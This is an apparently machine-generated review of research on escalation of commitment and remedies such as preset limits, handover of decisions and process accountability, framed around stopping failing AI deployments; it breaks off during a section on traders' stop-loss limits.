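# Interventions against escalation of commitment in organizations: what the evidence shows and what could help halt AI deployments

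## What escalation of commitment is and how remedies are tested

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a course of action after evidence shows that it is failing. De-escalation means reducing or ending such a commitment. Psychologists and management researchers have studied both since the 1970s, in settings such as bank lending, product launches and gambling. The standard example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Early in its development, costs had already far exceeded expectations and the commercial prospects were unclear, but its backers kept funding it, arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent.

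An organization that runs an AI deployment (an AI system already in use by customers, staff or the public) could fall into the same pattern. The people who launched the system might keep it running despite growing evidence that it performs badly. Nearly all the research on remedies concerns other kinds of project, so its relevance to AI deployments depends on what it measures and how far its basic finding holds.

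### When persistence is the right choice

Many decisions to continue a troubled project are correct. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a new claims-handling system and needs another $3 million to finish it. The system will bring in $10 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The $8 million is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it.

If the managers put the chance of success at 50 percent, finishing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = $2 million on average, so they should finish. They still expect to lose $6 million on the whole venture, but stopping would lose them $8 million. Then a pilot goes badly, and an honest estimate of the chance of success drops to 20 percent. Finishing is now worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −$1 million on average, so they should stop.

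In general, let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the gain from success, *C* the cost still to come, *S* the money already spent, and *A* the value of the best other use of the resources (zero in the example). Continuing yields *pV − C − S*, and stopping yields *A − S*. *S* is in both, so it cancels, and continuing makes sense only if *pV − C* is greater than *A*.

Escalation means continuing a project when the evidence available at the time favored stopping. In the example, the break-even chance of success is 30 percent, so the managers should still finish if bad news lowers their estimate from 50 percent to 35. Eventual failure doesn't prove that anybody escalated, because half of the projects that managers rightly continue at even odds will fail.

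The opposite mistake is a false stop, which means ending a project that would have succeeded or was doing no harm. Researchers study false stops much less, partly because there is little evidence of what a cancelled project would have earned.

### Staw's 1976 experiment

Most later studies adapt an experiment that Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, published as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in detail. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million to put into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products.

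Staw varied who made that first choice. Some students made it themselves, while others learned that another financial officer had already made it. Everyone then saw financial results for the following five years, which Staw also varied. In the good-news version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the bad-news version, the chosen division had declined further and the other had recovered. Finally, each student divided a further $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by the amount that went to the division chosen the first time.

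Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and then received bad news. The responsibility effect is the finding that, after bad news, people who made the first decision invest more in it than people who did not. Staw attributed this to self-justification. In his account, moving the money would amount to admitting a mistake, and a person who inherited the mistake would have nothing to admit. Responsibility shifted the allocations by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49, where *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group), a medium-sized effect by the conventions of psychology.

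The strength of the design is that both groups read the same figures, so the figures cannot explain the gap between them. But the groups differ in preference as well as responsibility, as Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey pointed out in 2009. People who choose a division mostly choose the one they prefer, while people who inherit a choice may or may not like it. Someone who thought Consumer Products was the better bet from the start may have good reasons to stick with it despite poor results. When the three researchers measured preferences directly, they found that preferences accounted for the effect of responsibility.

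### How firmly the effect stands

The broad literature looks solid. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled results from a field that then had more than 160 studies. They found strong evidence that money and time already spent are associated with more escalation, and they also gave weight to the wish to save face. They found a small effect of preference, which they thought was too weak to explain all of the responsibility effect. They also found no difference between studies in which participants really made the first decision and studies in which the experimenter assigned it to them. This fits poorly with Staw's account, because real responsibility should lead to more escalation than assigned responsibility.

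A meta-analysis is also only as reliable as the experiments in it, and for decades hardly anyone closely replicated Staw's own experiment. Looser replications had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, list an experiment on simulated managerial decisions that found escalation, one in marketing that did not, and one in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not.

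Their own attempt failed. They translated Staw's materials into Polish, recruited 425 people, and dropped those who had rushed through the survey or left it open for most of an hour. The remaining 365 gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about half as large as Staw's, but they found no such effect. Allocations were much the same whether or not the participant had made the first choice (*p* = 0.83), and bad news did not change that (*p* = 0.70). Participants gave somewhat more to the division that was doing well. Boredom does not seem to explain the result, since only 40 participants took the easy option of an even split, and removing them changed almost nothing.

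Białek and colleagues left out one step of Staw's experiment, in which the students who made the first choice wrote a short justification of it. They dropped the step because Staw's hypothesis never mentions it and because writing about a choice also helps people remember it. Those are fair methodological reasons. But if escalation comes from the need to justify oneself, writing a justification may be what triggers it, and managers in real organizations routinely write justifications in business cases and board papers.

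Dhanda and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, meaning they publicly fixed the analysis in advance. It stayed closer to the original, and they reported partial support with 400 online participants. The averages below show how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| News about the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
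|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

After bad news, people who had made the first choice gave it $1.42 million more than people who had inherited it, a gap of a little under a third of a standard deviation. This result agrees with Staw. But the gap was wider after good news, at $2.47 million, and people gave the most to their own successful choices. The results therefore lack Staw's distinctive pattern, in which commitment is highest when one's own choice is failing. They look more like a general fondness for one's own choices, which fits the preference account at least as well as it fits self-justification.

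The bottom row also shows how modest "escalation" can be in this kind of experiment. An even split would have given each division $10 million. On average, the responsible participants gave their failing division less than that, so they still favored the other division, but less strongly than participants who weren't responsible. In a third study in the same paper, Dhanda and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2007 experiment on responsibility and the fear of regret, and found neither effect.

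Experiments with real money support the basic idea more strongly. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, recreated Staw's situation under the rules of experimental economics and found that people responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2021), Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had participants work for a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23 percent kept the worse ticket, and ordinary attachment to things one owns explained only about a third of that.

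The most informative of these tests here is in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023). In the first experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. To see another shared card, players had to invest 10 points at first, then 20, 40, 80 and 160. At each stage they could invest or quit and keep their remaining points. In half the rounds, the computer had already made the opening investments. Players were more likely to keep investing when they had made the earlier investments themselves. In two further experiments, the effect remained after the researchers accounted for whether players had liked the initial investment, which is evidence that preference doesn't explain the whole effect.

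Language models given Staw's task behave differently again. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reports 2,000 runs in which the models' funding decisions closely followed the financial results. The models gave a failing division about half a standard deviation *less* when the prompt made them responsible for it than when it didn't. They may well have met this experiment in their training data, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI adviser would judge a real project.

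On balance, people do sometimes over-invest in failing choices, by varying amounts, and they probably do so more when they made the choice themselves. This effect of personal responsibility is smaller and more dependent on circumstances than in the textbook account, so a remedy designed around it is likely to bring a modest gain.

### Four tactics and the advice behind them

Much of the testing of remedies goes back to a long review of escalation that Staw and Jerry Ross published in 1987. It ended by advising managers to, among other things, separate responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, and reduce the risk of failure. This advice rested mainly on studies of students in controlled settings. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested these two recommendations in a working organization and found conditional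 support for separating responsibility but none for reducing the risk of failure. In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared a set of tactics in a single experiment. FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies*, part of a public atlas of repeated studies, lists a failed replication of that experiment.

Four tactics have enough evidence behind them to be worth examining closely, and each goes after a different cause.

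A preset limit is a measurable level, fixed before a project starts, at which the project must stop or change. The argument for setting it early is that nobody has losses to recover yet. People who are already behind will often take a gamble they would otherwise refuse, because it offers a chance to break even. Doerflinger and colleagues found that players invested more in a game when its outcomes were described as losses than when the same outcomes were described as gains.

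Handover gives the decision to continue or stop to someone who did not make the original decision. The idea follows directly from the responsibility effect, so its promise depends on how strong that effect is. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) found that managers could become committed to a losing new product without having taken part in the decision to launch it. Handover may not be enough, because optimistic beliefs about a project can pass to a successor.

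Process accountability means judging people on how they made a decision, while outcome accountability means judging them on how it turned out. A manager judged only on the outcome has a reason to keep a failing project going, since only a late recovery would earn a good evaluation. If managers are judged on their reasoning instead, they can stop a project and still be evaluated well.

Many failing projects also continue through inertia, without anyone deciding that they should, because their budgets renew automatically and the question is never on a meeting's agenda. A review point is a date or event, set in advance, at which managers must decide again whether to continue.

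### What a good test needs

Failing projects tend to end eventually, even without intervention, and organizations often introduce a new rule when things are at their worst. So a company that introduces review points and then cancels three projects has learned very little about whether the reviews work. A proper test needs a comparison group that faces the same bad news without the tactic. In the laboratory, researchers create one by assigning people at random. Elsewhere, they have to find a natural experiment, in which a real event or rule changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a bank might rotate its loan officers on a fixed timetable.

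A test of a remedy also needs a comparison group that escalates. Otherwise, a null result may mean that the remedy doesn't work or that the problem it targets never appeared. In the Polish replication, for example, participants showed no responsibility effect, so a remedy aimed at that effect would have had nothing to remove.

Stakes matter too, because participants lose nothing by either abandoning or persisting with an imaginary division of an imaginary company. Doerflinger and colleagues searched for earlier experiments on responsibility with real consequences and found almost none. The exception they discuss, by Kirby and Davis, had participants solve anagrams for a fictional company whose profits were converted into raffle tickets, but the bad news was invented and everyone ended up with the same number of tickets. The poker game paid real money, but the bonus was at most €7.80, and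 a manager with a reputation to protect has far more reason to persist.

The requirement that studies most often miss is a count of false stops, meaning sound projects that get stopped. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 20 are failing. Without intervention, managers stop 8 of the failing projects and 4 of the 80 sound ones. Under a new tactic, they stop 16 failing projects and 20 sound ones. A researcher who looks only at the failing projects will correctly report that the tactic doubled the rate of stopping. But if each failing project left running loses $1 million and each sound one earns $1 million, the tactic saved $8 million and gave up $16 million in earnings. Where a failing system injures people, an organization might reasonably accept several false stops to prevent one case of escalation, but it needs counts of both to make that trade knowingly.

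Staw's design cannot provide that count because there is no correct way to divide the $20 million, since the failing division might be about to recover. If a tactic lowers the allocation, the figures don't show whether it cured a bias or made people timid. The poker game avoids this problem because the cards on the table fix the odds of losing, so the researchers could work out whether each decision to pay or quit was a good one. Players who had made the earlier investments themselves stayed too long in bad rounds, while players who had not were more likely to quit rounds that were worth playing. Taking away responsibility reduced one error but increased the other, which is a serious concern for handover in particular.

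## Six tactics compared in one experiment, and a failed replication

Simonson and Staw compared six tactics in a 1992 experiment. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix describe Simonson and Staw's paper as the first to develop and compare remedies.

The experiment followed the pattern of Staw's earlier work, but the researchers varied the instructions. They measured how much people allocated to the losing course of action after the bad news.

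| Tactic | What participants did or learned | Commitment after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | They set out minimum target levels, and missing these would lead to a change of policy | Lower |
| Less threatening failure | The instructions eased their worry about having to justify themselves | Lower |
| Process accountability | They learned that evaluators would judge how well they made their decisions | Lower |
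| Outcome accountability | They learned that evaluators would judge how effective their first investment had been | Higher |
| Thorough weighing | They wrote a detailed outline of the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No reduction |
| Decisions as a test of ability | They learned that their decisions were reliable indicators of their abilities | Not among the three best tactics |

The six tactics came from two ideas about why people escalate, which are that they reason badly and that they need to justify themselves. Minimum targets and a written outline should help people reason more accurately, while making failure less threatening should weaken the need for self-justification. The other three tactics could reduce or increase escalation, because someone who expects to be judged may think harder or may become more anxious to defend the first choice.

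Pala and colleagues interpret the results as support for the self-justification account. Commitment fell when failure became less threatening and rose when participants had to answer for how their investment turned out, as the account predicts.

There are general reasons to be careful with a ranking like this. The best three of six tactics are likely to be partly the lucky ones, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find smaller effects for them. Experiments of this type also tend to compare every tactic with the same untreated group. If that group happened to invest unusually heavily, several tactics would look effective at once. (That couldn't explain the result for outcome accountability, which went the other way.)

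### Why the basis of an evaluation might matter

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting that others will evaluate a decision and that one will have to give reasons for it. The claims-handling system from the previous section shows how much the basis of the evaluation can matter.

After the bad pilot, with $8 million spent and a 20 percent chance of success, paying the last $3 million would lose the company $1 million on average. But a manager who is evaluated on the outcome does better by continuing, unless the evaluators regard an $11 million failure as much worse than an $8 million one. Stopping guarantees a failure on the manager's record, which continuing has a one in five chance of avoiding.

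This problem was especially severe in the 1992 experiment because participants were told they would be evaluated on their *initial* investment, which had already gone badly. Committing more was the obvious way to make that first decision look right in the end.

Anxiety could add to the effect. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* cites research in which people who had to answer for results became so apprehensive that they thought in less complex ways, paid less attention and made worse decisions overall. Many scholars therefore recommend process accountability, which they expect to encourage reflection and learning.

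Under process accountability, the evaluators would ask the claims-system manager what the pilot showed and how it changed the estimated chance of success. A manager who explained that the chance had fallen below the 30 percent break-even point could stop and still get a good evaluation. But a manager who wanted to continue could report an estimate of 35 percent, and the reasoning would look just as sound. The evaluators therefore need to be able to check the inputs to a decision as well as the logic.

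Process accountability may also suit some kinds of judgment better than others. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it could improve the quality of judgments that combine several pieces of information, but they dispute that it is always the better choice.

In the 1992 experiment, participants who wrote out the pros and cons of each option showed no drop in commitment. This is puzzling if process accountability works by making people weigh the evidence more carefully, because telling them directly to do so should then help too. Simonson and Staw suggested that general instructions may be too vague and that people may need someone to point them to the parts of the decision that matter.

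Pala and colleagues tested something close to that suggestion. They asked business students to play a board member of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a discounting strategy. Each student wrote a paragraph defending the strategy, invested up to €1 million in it, and then learned that it was doing badly. Some students got no help. Others received a list of factors that the company should monitor, or a causal loop diagram, which shows how such factors affect one another.

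Among the 116 students in the results, those without help put an average of €624,000 into the strategy the second time, compared with €489,000 for those with the list and €433,000 for those with the diagram. The diagram group invested about half a standard deviation less than the group without help, although the overall comparison of the three groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.061). The diagram did not reliably reduce investment more than the list did.

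So specific pointers may work better than a general instruction to think hard. But the students believed that the list and the diagram came from research by their company, so they may just have responded to new information. All three groups also cut their investment after the bad news, from about €760,000 on average, and the case gives no basis for judging how large the cut should have been.

### Two attempts to repeat the accountability result

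In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) set out to build on the 1992 findings, not to overturn them. They wanted to test how the two kinds of accountability combine, which matters in practice because a manager will often have to answer for both.

In their first experiment, they kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, but they failed to reproduce either effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation than the one in the original study, and again found no effect of accountability.

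The second experiment addresses two of the easiest excuses for a null result, that participants barely noticed the instruction and that the sample was too small to reveal its effect. A defender of the original could still argue that the new participants weren't escalating much, so process accountability had little to reduce. But that wouldn't explain the null result for outcome accountability, which is supposed to increase commitment and would have had plenty of room to do so.

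A related project had a similar result. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage, 2023) describes two experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Neither kind of accountability changed it. This evidence isn't fully independent, since Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage worked on both projects, and loss aversion is at most one contributor to escalation. Still, it makes it less likely that the 2021 result was a quirk of one investment task.

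Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not retest the 1992 results for minimum targets or for making failure less threatening, and FORRT lists no other replication of the experiment. The failed replication is a modest reason to trust those two results less, because they came from the same study as the accountability results, but it is not direct evidence against them. Other researchers have since tested preset limits with product managers and share traders. The case for making failure less threatening is weaker, since Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found no support for it in a working organization.

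### Whether process accountability needs time

In most experiments on escalation, participants make one decision after one piece of bad news. Real projects produce a stream of news, and Moser, Wolff and Soucek argue in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* that this changes the effect of accountability. People who expect to explain their reasoning want to be well informed, and often they can learn more about a project only by continuing it. Accountability therefore gives them a reason to continue early on, but once the bad news has become consistent, they should stop sooner than people who don't expect to explain themselves.

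To test this, they gave university students a computer task that took about 45 minutes. Each student played a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee through a 22-month program. At each of eight stages, the student saw an inbox with five or six items about the trainee, most of them negative, and could open as many as seemed useful. The student then decided whether to keep, dismiss or transfer the trainee. The researchers measured escalation by how long the student kept the trainee.

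The experiment had three groups. The first was told that a human resources committee had selected the trainee. The second was told that they had selected the trainee themselves. The third was told this too, and also that a committee of experts would ask them to explain the quality of their decision process. The sample question was "Which principles have directed your activities during the training program?"

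Students showed the responsibility effect. At any given stage, their odds of keeping the trainee were a little less than half as high when the committee had chosen the trainee as when they had chosen the trainee themselves. The task therefore produced some escalation that accountability could reduce.

The evidence that accountability reduced escalation is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main significant test (*p* = 0.03) assumed that students with a committee-selected trainee would quit first, accountable students would quit next, and unaccountable students who had made the selection would persist longest. The first and last groups already differed, and that difference could produce much of the result even if accountability did very little. The same objection applies to another test, which compared the unaccountable students who had made the selection with the other two groups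 combined and did not reach significance (*p* = 0.07).

The evidence on timing is also mixed. The researchers treated the stages after the third as late and checked whether each pattern fit the data better when applied only to those stages. The comparison of unaccountable selectors with everyone else fit better in the late stages alone, but the three-group order fit slightly better across all stages. The analysis included 76 students, about 25 in each group, so differences this small could easily be noise.

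The clearer result was that students who expected to face the experts were much less likely to favor good news about the trainee when choosing which items to open, especially in the early stages. In the late stages, students in general leaned more toward good news. The difference between the groups fits the idea that accountability improves how people weigh evidence, but the accountable students also received instructions to gather information carefully, which might have been enough to produce the difference. Biased reading is also not an established part of escalation. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) looked for it in three experiments and did not find it. Moser and colleagues think those experiments may have missed it because their scenarios changed less over time.

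Even if accountability needs more time to work, that would not explain the failure to replicate the 1992 finding. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the original procedure closely in their first experiment, so accountability had about as much time to work as it did in the original. If it needs longer than that, the 1992 experiment should not have shown an effect either. Process accountability might still help in long projects with repeated decisions, the kind that matter most to organizations.

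Another positive result comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people escalated less when they were told, before deciding, that they would have to account for themselves to an audience they did not know. An advantage of an unknown audience is that people can't simply tailor the decision to please evaluators when they don't know what those evaluators want to hear.

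### Who is watching

In most organizations, people know their audience well. It may be an executive who championed the project or a board that wants good news, and different audiences may push people in different directions.

Kirby and Davis (1998), in *A study of escalating commitment in principal-agent relationships*, studied an audience with a direct interest in the decision. An agent makes decisions on behalf of a principal, as a fund manager does for an investor. Kirby and Davis objected that participants in earlier experiments had nobody to answer to, so they put people into actual principal-agent pairs and varied whether the principal monitored the agent's investment choices. Responsible agents escalated even though they could switch to a safer or a riskier alternative. Monitoring made escalation less likely.

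This result can be reconciled with the failed replication because monitoring isn't the same as process accountability. The principal could see what the agent chose, whereas process accountability concerns the reasons behind a choice. A real person watching may also affect behavior more than an instruction about a later evaluation. If both findings are right, they suggest that visible oversight matters more than what people are told they will be judged on, but that is a guess from one experiment in which the stakes were only raffle tickets.

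Monitoring also made agents less willing to pursue risky investments in general, so it may have worked by making them timid. If so, it would also lead them to stop projects they should continue. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded Schulz-Hardt to study this problem from 2012 to 2016. DFG's *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment* notes that earlier tests of remedies had all treated stopping as the correct answer, so they could not distinguish timidity from better judgment.

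Other audiences may reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three preregistered experiments with online participants in the United States. They recruited 3,888 people and kept the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90 percent of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive paid to finish the inferior product, and others read that the executive abandoned it to cut the company's losses. The executive who carried on got higher ratings for both integrity and benevolence, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation each. The difference in rated ability was less than half as large and might have been due to chance.

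The second experiment added money. Participants learned how another person had decided in the same scenario, and then played a trust game, in which they could send that person any part of a small bonus. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, so sending money paid off only if the other person returned enough of it. Participants sent 29 percent more to people who had escalated, or roughly 60 percent of the bonus compared with 47 percent. (The other person was fictitious, so the researchers could assign the decision at random.)

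If observers trust people who persist, making a decision more visible could make people more tempted to persist. The third experiment tested this. Some participants knew that an observer would see their choice and might send more or less money because of it, while others knew their choice would stay private. Visibility made no detectable difference. The odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32), so a large effect is unlikely.

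Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. Another possibility is that participants didn't foresee the reward for persisting. In that case, experienced managers might respond to it much more strongly, because they have had years to learn what their superiors reward.

The sums were small and the players met only once, so the experiments can't show how much colleagues would reward persistence. They do suggest why calling for more accountability in general might not work well. Managers have a reason to continue when their audience mainly values loyalty and consistency, but might not when it consists of experts who examine their reasoning. However, even observers' ratings of ability slightly favored the executive who carried on over the one who cut the company's losses.

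Organizations may find this preference hard to change because it is partly justified. In the third experiment, participants who escalated later returned 15 percent more money to their partners than those who did not, a small difference but in the direction observers expected. Dorison and colleagues recommend that organizations let people earn trust by openly weighing costs and benefits at important decision points, so they can stop a project without damaging their reputations.

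## Limits set in advance by product managers and share traders

In Simonson and Staw's 1992 experiment, participants put less money into a failing choice if they had set minimum targets for it. Later studies of product launches and financial trading tested similar limits. Their results depend heavily on who sets the limit and who can change it after bad news.

Suppose a company launches a product that it expects to take 35 percent of the market, and sets a minimum of 25 percent in advance. This limit can have one of three strengths. With a *stated* limit, the product manager writes down the figure but remains free to decide what to do if the share falls below it. With an *imposed* limit, the board sets the figure and the manager can't change it, but someone still has to act on it. With a *self-executing* limit, the consequence follows without another decision. For example, the product's funding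 ends as soon as its share drops below 25 percent.

### Executives with a failing product

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased toward keeping it, so the researchers tested five decision aids.

Better information did not help much. Nor did having executives commit themselves, at launch, to a stopping rule of their own. Two other aids were more effective: having executives commit at launch to a rule that was already fixed for them, and bringing in a new decision-maker when the time came to stop or continue. The new decision-maker had a marginal advantage over the fixed rule. (This is the tactic that Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, later re-examined.)

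Neither aid removed the bias. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that between 45 and 100 percent of the executives kept the product, depending on the condition. In the control group, the benchmark for the aids, 34 percent (14 of 41) kept it. The researchers also gave the financial information to 20 academic experts, and all of them chose to stop.

Even in the most effective condition, the share who continued was 11 percentage points above the benchmark. If the groups were all about as large as the control group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that some aids worked better than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that none worked completely.

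A third of the control group kept a product that every expert would have dropped, so some executives may simply have misjudged the figures. A fixed rule could help them too, because the calculation has already been done. The rule may have worked partly by correcting ordinary errors, or because executives took it as an instruction, and not only by reducing their attachment to the product.

### How managers get around their own limits

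A self-chosen limit could fail in at least two ways. Executives might set it so low that the product never reaches it, or set a sensible limit and then disregard it. A company could address the first problem by having someone check the limit at launch, but the second requires taking away some of the executives' discretion after launch.

Biased judgment could cause either failure, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues studied in detail how such bias arises. Their participants read about the Quality Valve Company, which was considering investing $2.5 million in machinery to make an improved emissions valve for trucks. According to an analyst's report, market share would determine 70 percent of the product's financial success, a competitor's response 22 percent, and market growth 8 percent.

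Two years after the launch, the product's market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem the company could not correct. The market had grown faster than expected, there was no news about the competitor, and the sales force was happy with the product. Continuing was worth much less than selling the equipment at its guaranteed price, but 68 of the 130 participants in the analysis (52 percent) kept the product.

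The researchers modeled a person's overall view of a product as the sum of the person's ratings of each factor, weighted by the factor's importance. Bad news should lower the rating of whatever has gone badly. In the valve case, it should not have changed the weights, since nothing had happened to make market share less important to profits.

Bias can affect both the ratings and the weights in the sum. In the model, a person's new rating of market share depends on the new information, their earlier rating of market share, and their earlier overall opinion of the product. Only the first two should affect the rating, because liking a product is not evidence of how well it sells. People may also give less weight to a factor right after it has turned out badly.

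The following example uses invented ratings on a nine-point scale, where 5 is neutral.

| Factor | Rating after two years | Analyst's weight | Manager's revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 3 | 70% | 40% |
| Competitor's response | 5 | 22% | 22% |
| Market growth | 7 | 8% | 38% |
| **Overall score** | | **3.8** | **5.0** |

With the analyst's weights, the product is clearly in trouble. The manager raises the score to neutral by giving growth more weight. If the manager also rates the market share at 4 instead of 3, the score rises to 5.4 and the product looks worth keeping, even though the manager has not denied any of the facts.

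This kind of reasoning can undermine a stated limit. A manager whose product has 22 percent of the market can accept that figure and still argue that the 25 percent limit reflected an outdated view of the market. The argument is hard to reject because it is sometimes true. A manager who wrote the limit is also the natural authority on its purpose, but if somebody else wrote it, the manager has to persuade that person.

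Optimism can also weaken a limit when it is being set. A manager who confidently expects 40 percent of the market may see little need for a demanding minimum, or may choose one so low that only a disastrous result would fall below it.

Neither experiment directly tested whether managers reinterpret their own rules. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarizes related evidence from two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024), with 208 participants in total. People escalated most when pursuing goals they had set themselves, less with assigned goals, and least with inherited ones. Responsibility did not explain the differences. The results suggest that setting the goal oneself matters in its own right, although a goal is not the same as a stopping limit.

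### When results fall just short of the limit

Imposed limits can backfire too. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, adapted the valve case for 128 business students. Some learned that the product's market share had to be at least 25 percent, while the others were given no minimum. All then read that its share was 25.25 percent after one year and 23.75 percent after two.

The product had therefore breached the limit. But students who knew about the limit were more likely to continue with the product than students who did not. They also viewed its performance less negatively. On a nine-point scale where higher scores meant worse performance, students responsible for the launch gave an average of 3.7 with the limit and 4.6 without it. Among students who took over the product later, the averages were 4.6 and 5.4.

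Liang argues that the limit became a goal. The company's real objective was higher and harder to reach, so students focused on the 25 percent limit instead. People also tend to try harder as they get closer to a goal, an effect psychologists first observed in rats running toward food. A product only 1.25 percentage points short may have seemed nearly successful.

A less psychological explanation is that students learned from the limit what the company would tolerate. Someone who knows that 25 percent is acceptable can reasonably conclude that 23.75 percent is not a disaster. Students without a limit could compare the results only with the original objective. On this reading, the students given a limit responded sensibly to a lower standard, although the forecast still favored stopping.

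This seems to conflict with Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's finding that a fixed rule was one of the most effective aids. But their executives committed themselves to the rule at launch, whereas Liang's students merely learned that a minimum existed. Liang also chose results very close to the limit, where people are probably most tempted to make an exception. An experiment would have to vary both the commitment and the size of the shortfall to show which difference matters more.

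A company that imposes a limit of 25 percent should decide before launch what will happen at 24 percent. If the plan is for the product manager to review the situation, the limit is not much stronger than one the manager set alone.

### How the last mistake affects the next decision

A manager's response to a missed target may also depend on what went wrong last time. Nickel and colleagues tested this with 126 managers from a European survey panel, all of whom had recently taken part in decisions about new products.

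Each manager played the head of innovation at a company that makes car sensors. The company reviewed its projects at fixed points and required any product it launched to meet three targets: annual profits above €500,000, annual sales above €30 million, and a market share above 30 percent. On the manager's recommendation, it had spent €15.68 million developing an airbag sensor. Launching the sensor would cost another €3 million, and the forecasts missed all three targets:

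| Measure | Target | Forecast for the airbag sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | More than €500,000 | €250,000 |
| Annual sales | More than €30 million | €21.5 million |
| Market share | More than 30% | 22.5% |

The €15.68 million was a sunk cost, so the missed targets do not prove that stopping was right. But unless the profit forecast already allowed for the launch cost, the sensor would need 12 years to earn back the remaining €3 million, which few managers would consider a good investment.

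Before deciding, the managers read about an earlier project, a brake sensor. Half learned that they had supported its launch and that it had then failed. The other half learned that they had made a false stop. They had advised caution, the company had held the product back, and a competitor had succeeded with something similar.

Managers who had made the false stop were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale (*p* = 0.036). The effect was fairly small, since the type of mistake, the managers' willingness to take risks and their knowledge of the industry together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

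The experiment had no group without an earlier mistake, so the difference could mean that a false stop makes managers persist, that a failed launch makes them cautious, or both. Nickel and colleagues cite two experiments by Ku (2008) in which people escalated less in a task if they regretted escalating in an earlier one, so at least part of the difference may come from caution after a failed launch.

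In their second study, 176 managers from an American panel reviewed two projects at a chemical company. This time, the managers' own decisions about the first project led them to one mistake or the other. That made the experience more realistic, but the managers were no longer randomly assigned to groups. A cautious person might be more likely to stop both projects for reasons unrelated to regret.

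Managers who had kept a failing project going expected to regret doing so again, which reduced escalation only among those who were not strongly focused on security and avoiding losses. Managers who had stopped a promising project expected to regret stopping another, which increased escalation only among those who were strongly focused on ambitions and gains. Effects that appear only in some kinds of people are often hard to replicate, so the first study's simpler finding deserves more confidence.

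If recent mistakes affect how managers respond to a missed target, they could also affect the targets that managers set. A manager who has just watched a competitor succeed with an idea that the manager's own company cancelled may set a very lenient limit for the next project. A company could guard against this by using the same method to set limits for all similar projects. That would also make it harder for a manager to argue that the current project is a special case.

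### Traders who move their own limits

Managers in these experiments could always decide to continue after a missed target, but financial traders can set limits that take effect automatically. A stop-loss order closes a position when its loss reaches a chosen level, and a take-profit order closes it when its gain reaches a chosen level.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared people's plans for taking risks with what they then did. Their 2023 working paper of the same title describes records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage from June 2013 to August 2015. Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates, not company shares, and most used borrowed money. The typical trade lasted a few hours.

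The brokerage required traders to set a loss limit and a gain limit whenever they opened a position. The position closed automatically if the price reached either limit, but until then the trader could move the limits or close the position by hand. The researchers could therefore see the original plan and every later change.

About 46 percent of traders most often set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, for example by planning to close the trade after a 10 percent loss or a 20 percent gain. Another 32 percent most often did the reverse, and 22 percent set the two limits at equal distances, which was the brokerage's default.

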